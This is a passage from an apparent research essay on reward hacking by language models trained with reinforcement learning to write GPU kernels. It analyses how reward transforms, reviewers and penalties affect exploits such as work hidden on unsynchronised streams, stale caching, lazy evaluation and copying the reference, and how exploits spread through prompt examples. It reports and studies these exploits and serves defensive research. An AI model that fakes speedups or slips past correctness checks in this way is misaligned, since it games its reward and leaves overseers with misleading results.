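If all three hold, the exploit earns at least as much as the honest kernel. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the reward, so it covers caps, logarithms and milestones. It also covers normalisation within a group, because subtracting the same mean from every reward and dividing by the same standard deviation doesn't change their order.

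A transform can still shrink or eliminate the exploit's lead over honest kernels. With a 3× cap, an 18× exploit and an honest 3× kernel both get a reward of 3.3, while an honest 1.4× kernel gets only 1.7. Under CUDA Agent's milestones, the exploit ties with any honest kernel that beats both baselines by more than 5%.

To give the exploit a lower reward than an honest kernel, a project has to make one of the premises false. The first is false if a reviewer rejects the kernel, the second if the timer waits for all the work to finish, and the third if speedups above a threshold get no reward. That last change also removes the reward for real speedups above the threshold.

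A reward can also break the third premise by measuring something other than speed. Dr. Kernel rewards the share of GPU time spent in the model's own code, so a copy of the reference earns about 2.00 and a legitimate kernel at the same speed can earn 2.86. CUDA-L1 also uses measures other than speed for suspicious kernels. According to Li and colleagues' blog post, when a reward is high and their confidence in it is low, they reduce it further based on how consistent the kernel's results are and how well its optimisations match known patterns. They don't give the formula. A false 18× speedup could then earn less than a real 2× speedup, but so could a real optimisation that nobody has seen before.

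Training reinforces individual attempts, so an exploit that ties with an honest kernel on reward can still have an advantage if it succeeds more often. If the exploit always passes and the honest kernel is correct half the time, the exploit averages 3 under the milestones and the honest kernel averages 1. The exploit is the worse choice only if it fails often enough.

### How often the exploit has to pass

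Exploits do fail sometimes. CUDA-L1's result caching got through only when a stale answer happened to fall within the tolerance, and its reviewer caught some of the others. So suppose the model can write an honest 1.4× kernel that is correct half the time, or an exploit measured at 18× that passes with probability *p*. If a failed attempt earns the same either way, the two choices have equal average rewards when

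*p* = 0.5 × (honest kernel's reward − failure's reward) / (exploit's reward − failure's reward)

| Reward | Failure | Honest 1.4× kernel | 18× exploit | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin's score | 0 | 1.7 | 18.3 | 4.6% |
| Kevin's score, speed capped at 3× | 0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 25.8% |
| CudaPerf's clipped logarithm | −2 | 0.49 | 4 | 20.7% |
| AMDKernelVault's capped squared logarithm | 0.4 | 1.49 | 2.9 | 21.8% |
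| CUDA Agent's milestones | −1 | 3 | 3 | 50% |

Under Kevin's score, an exploit that fails nineteen times out of twenty still earns more reward on average than a legitimate kernel. Capping the speed term more than quintuples the pass rate the exploit needs to be worth trying.

These figures assume that failed attempts compile but give wrong output on every test, that timing is exact, and that the model gets one turn. The milestone figures also assume that torch.compile runs 1.3 times as fast as eager mode, so the honest kernel saves about 7% of torch.compile's time and earns the full 3. All the figures compare average rewards before normalisation. That suits *AMDKernelVault*, which subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and roughly suits CUDA Agent's PPO. Kevin does divide by the standard deviation, so its two percentages are a better guide to the reward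 than to the training update.

No break-even in the table exceeds 50%, the rate at which the honest kernel succeeds. Because the transforms are monotonic, the exploit's reward is never below the honest kernel's, so the fraction in the formula never exceeds 1. A monotonic transform of the measured speedup therefore can't deter an exploit that passes as often as the honest kernel is correct.

The milestones reach the 50% limit only because a 1.4× kernel already earns the top reward. If the honest kernel runs at 1.1×, it beats eager mode but not torch.compile, and the break-even falls to 37.5%. At 1.0× it is 25%. The capped score reaches 50% when the honest kernel runs at 3×, and AMDKernelVault's reward reaches it at 4×. Few honest kernels are that fast, so the milestones deter exploits better at ordinary speedups.

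By this calculation, capping Kevin's score at 3× changes which choice is better only for exploits that pass between 4.6% and 25.8% of the time. Many exploits fall outside that range. A kernel that hides its work on an extra stream, for example, gives the right output on every run because the work finishes before the harness compares the results, so *p* is close to 1. Stale caching passes only occasionally, but training reinforces the attempts that pass, so an unreliable exploit may become reliable before its low average reward discourages it.

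A reviewer can lower *p* enough for the choice of transform to matter. If CUDA-L1's reviewer catches 60% of exploits, which is one reading of its reported accuracy, the other 40% go undetected. At that rate, the exploit still earns more reward on average than the honest kernel under the 3× cap and both logarithms, but not under the milestones.

### Copies and modest false speedups

A cap does not reduce the reward for an exploit whose speedup is below the cap. The table uses the same honest 1.4× kernel and gives the break-even pass rate for a copy of the reference and for two false speedups.

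| Reward | Copy at 1.0× | False 2.9× | False 18× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin's score | 65% | 27% | 4.6% |
| Kevin's score, speed capped at 3× | 65% | 27% | 25.8% |
| AMDKernelVault's capped squared logarithm | 54% | 29% | 21.8% |
| CUDA Agent's milestones | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Adding the cap to Kevin's score changes only the last column. Copies need a much higher pass rate than inflating exploits, but they easily reach it because the reference's output is correct by definition. Under Kevin's score, a copy that always passes earns 1.3, while the honest attempt averages 0.85.

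The squared logarithm makes copying the reference slightly more attractive than the plain ratio does. An honest 1.4× kernel earns only 0.09 more than a copy, so there is less reason to risk a failure by attempting one. Under the milestones, a reliable copy and the honest attempt both earn an average reward of 1. Wrapping the reference in torch.compile earns 2 when it passes, so its average reward is higher than the honest attempt's if it passes more than two thirds of the time.

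Projects therefore use rules to prevent copying, such as the bans on PyTorch's operators in CUDA Agent and Kevin. But a ban on PyTorch operators wouldn't catch kernels that call cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, an exploit that Stanford's *KernelBench v0.1* lists as common.

Modest speedups can also come from the reference's settings. On the Hugging Face page for Li and colleagues' paper, a user who had tested some of CUDA-L1's published kernels wrote that speedups of up to about 3× usually came from PyTorch options that the reference had left off. Some of the kernels contained no custom CUDA code. The user picked five tasks at random, removed the framework options and corrected the timing, and found little or no speedup, always below 1.5×. Five tasks are a small sample, and a kernel that turns on a useful option does run faster. But if the user is right about the source of these gains, a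 3× cap would leave nearly all of them in the reward.

### Negative rewards for detected exploits

Under the rewards above, a detected exploit scores no lower than an ordinary failure, so the model risks little by trying one. A penalty for detected exploits would increase that risk, and it could make an exploit less rewarding than an honest kernel because the reward would no longer depend on speed alone.

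Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of 18× exploits, and the alternative is again the honest 1.4× kernel that is correct half the time. Under Kevin's score without a cap, the exploit averages 0.4 × 18.3 = 7.32 before penalties, so the penalty for each detected exploit would have to be about 10.8 to make the exploit worse than the honest kernel on average. Capping the speed term at 3× reduces the required penalty to about 0.8. If the reviewer catches only 10%, the required penalties are about 156 without the cap and 21 with it.

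A smaller penalty does less harm when the reviewer wrongly flags an honest kernel. If the reviewer flags 5% of correct honest kernels, a penalty of 10.8 cuts the average reward for an honest attempt by more than a third, while a penalty of 0.8 cuts it by about 7%. A large penalty also distorts normalisation. In a group of eight with two failures, five honest kernels between 1.0× and 2.0×, and one detected exploit, a penalty of 10.8 pushes the mean below zero. The two failures then get an advantage of +0.08, so training mildly reinforces broken code. With a penalty of 0.8, their advantage is −0.93.

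The cap is therefore useful here because it allows a smaller penalty. However, the penalty is never applied to an exploit that the reviewer always misses. It also increases the benefit of switching from a version that the reviewer catches to one that it misses. Without a cap, that benefit is 18.3 with no penalty and 29.1 with the penalty of 10.8. With the cap and the smaller penalty, it is 4.1.

Lowering the reward for all failures, exploits or not, has a weaker effect. If Kevin's score were −1 for every wrong kernel, the break-even pass rate for the 18× exploit would rise from 4.6% to 7.0% without the cap, and from 25.8% to 31.4% with it.

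### Why heavy-tailed errors are the dangerous ones

There is a theoretical reason to worry most about extreme false speedups. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies training on a reward that equals the true value of an output plus an error. Its setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a second model trained on people's judgements supplies the reward. Such training often includes a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much the trained model's outputs differ from the original model's.

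Whether the penalty keeps errors under control depends on how often large errors occur. An error is light-tailed if the probability of an error of size *t* falls at least exponentially as *t* grows, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly. Kwa and colleagues proved that relaxing the penalty leads to outputs of higher true value when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. When errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward with outputs no better than the original model's. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they warned that other sources of reward might not be.

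A speedup ratio could well be one of those sources. Suppose that the original model produces a false speedup of *t* or more with probability 1/*t*², and that exploits are to raise the average reward by 2:

- With exploits at 100×, 2% of attempts have to be exploits, up from 0.01%. The KL divergence is about 0.09.
- With exploits at 10,000×, only 0.02% of attempts have to be exploits. The KL divergence is about 0.002.

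The larger the false speedup, the less the model has to change, so no KL penalty of fixed strength can prevent the exploit. If the probability fell as e^(−*t*) instead, the divergence would stay at about 2 however large the speedup.

A cap removes this route to high rewards. If each of those 100× exploits earns 3, two thirds of all attempts have to be exploits to raise the average by 2. If exploits start at 0.01% of attempts, that requires a KL divergence of about 5.5, more than 60 times as large as without the cap.

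An ordinary logarithm would make the reward light-tailed without a cap. In the example, the probability of a speedup of *t* falls as 1/*t*², so the probability of a given logarithm falls exponentially. Squaring the logarithm makes the tail heavy again, because the probability of a reward of *x* then falls only exponentially in the square root of *x*, which is slower than any exponential in *x*. On this theory, AMDKernelVault's squared logarithm needs its 4× cap to prevent a heavy tail.

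The first version of the CUDA-L1 paper, by Li and colleagues, reported results from before the timer was fixed. On the A100, the median speedup was 1.81× and the maximum was 449×. On the H100, the maximum was 1,001×, and that one kernel accounted for more than a fifth of the average over 250 tasks. This spread is concerning, though it doesn't prove that the errors are heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense. Every measured speedup has a limit, because the clock can't register arbitrarily short times. But if the reference takes 10 milliseconds and a kernel seems to take 1 microsecond, the ratio is 10,000, and a limit that high offers no practical protection.

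Bounding the reward prevents a tiny change in the model from earning a huge reward, but the exploit still earns more than the honest kernel. Any KL penalty then has to counteract that difference. Baronio and colleagues set the KL penalty's weight to zero when training Kevin so that the model could move freely away from its starting point. With enough training, a capped exploit that always passes the correctness gate could still dominate Kevin's output.

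The reassuring part of the theorem also assumes that errors are independent of true value. An exploit violates this assumption because skipping the computation makes a kernel look fast while making it worthless, so the error is largest when the kernel is worthless.

### CUDA-L1 before and after the timer fix

CUDA-L1 is the best available record of an exploit that got past the checks during training. The table compares the A100 results in the first version of the paper with those in the current version.

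| | Mean | Median | 75th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 17.7× | 1.81× | 7.08× | 449× |
| Current version | 3.12× | 1.42× | 2.25× | 120× |

The 17.7× is very probably the 18× overall speedup that Li and colleagues later described as entirely fake and traced to hidden streams. Much of the drop is among the highest speedups, as expected if work was hidden in about a third of the kernels. But the median also fell, leaving it with only a little over 0.4 of real speedup.

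The first version already describes the half-hour timing runs and the use of a second GPU for suspicious speedups, and neither stopped the exploit. Li and colleagues removed it by stopping the timer only after every stream had finished, which made the second premise of the argument false.

The episode is weaker evidence about reward smoothing, CUDA-L1's clip on standardised rewards. The first version describes normalisation within each group and no clipping, so the stream exploit probably spread before smoothing was in use. The blog post describes smoothing, along with the reviewer and the database of known exploits. In that description, the team updates the rolling statistics μ and σ every 100 iterations, so until the next update, legitimate kernels would mostly determine the limit on a new exploit's reward.

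Lazy evaluation, the delayed multiplication that GitHub users spotted, probably came to light after the three kinds of exploit in the blog post, because Li and colleagues describe it in the current version of the paper but not in the post. This order suggests that the exploit reached the published kernels even though the reviewer and the smoothing were both in place. But the model may have written those kernels before the team added either defence.

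Even if smoothing was in use, it could not have given a lazy kernel a lower reward than an honest one. A very large false speedup would have received the maximum smoothed reward, 1.5, the same as a real speedup of that size. The fix was again a change to the harness.

Kevin's reward, by contrast, has no cap or logarithm. Baronio and colleagues tested the model on 100 tasks and took the fastest correct kernel for each. The average speedup was 1.10×, with 43 tasks at 1× or better and 20 at 1.5× or better. Given those figures, at most three tasks could have had false speedups of 18×. An uncapped reward evidently doesn't always lead to many large exploits when the harness blocks the ones the researchers know about. The average could still include smaller exploits, and Kevin's training lasted only 40 steps.

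Neither case isolates the effect of a transform on cheating. CUDA-L1 changed its timer, reward and checks between versions, and Kevin used a different model and harness. *CUDA Agent* compares rewards within one system but doesn't count exploits. A direct test would deliberately leave a known flaw open, such as the unsynchronised streams, train the same model with and without the cap, and count the kernels that use the flaw. If the monotonicity argument is right, the cap would at best slow the exploit's spread, since a hidden-stream kernel passes nearly every time.

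### Exploits that spread through the prompt

In CUDA-L1, an exploit can spread without any change to the model's weights, because every successful kernel joins a pool that supplies the two scored examples in later prompts. If one of those examples is an undetected exploit labelled 18×, the sensible response for the model is to imitate it.

The first version of the paper contains some evidence that this happened. Li and colleagues trained the model with different ways of choosing the examples while the timer was still broken:

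| Examples in the prompt | Mean speedup | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 11.4× | 3.92× |
| Chosen at random | 9.90× | 3.14× |
| Chosen with a preference for high scores | 17.7× | 7.08× |

Favoring high-scoring examples raised the mean by almost 80% over choosing examples at random. Since much of the 17.7× was false, part of the gain probably came from showing the model its own exploits. Part of it may be real, because good examples should also help a model that doesn't use exploits, and the current version still reports that choosing by score beats choosing at random.

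The same paper tested models that saw high-scoring kernels in the prompt but never had their weights updated. DeepSeek-R1's mean speedup rose from 0.90× to 5.16× and its maximum from 62.5× to 329×. OpenAI's o1 also reached 329×. After the timer fix, CUDA-L1's maximum on the same GPU was 120×, so some of those speedups were probably also false.

Capping the reward in the training update doesn't affect this route if the prompt still shows the raw speedup. The cap would have to apply to the displayed scores and to the choice of examples. With the selection rule's temperature at 10, for instance, a group of kernels with speedups around 18× is about five times as likely to be drawn first as a group around 2×. If the scores are capped at 3×, the ratio is about 1.1.

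The training update may not correct the problem either. GRPO compares attempts that share the same prompt. If that prompt contains an exploit and all the attempts copy it successfully, they earn nearly the same capped reward. The few differences between them are unrelated to the exploit, so the update doesn't discourage it, and all of these kernels join the pool. Fixing the timer wouldn't remove them, so a project that finds an exploit late would also have to re-time its stored kernels before showing them to the model.
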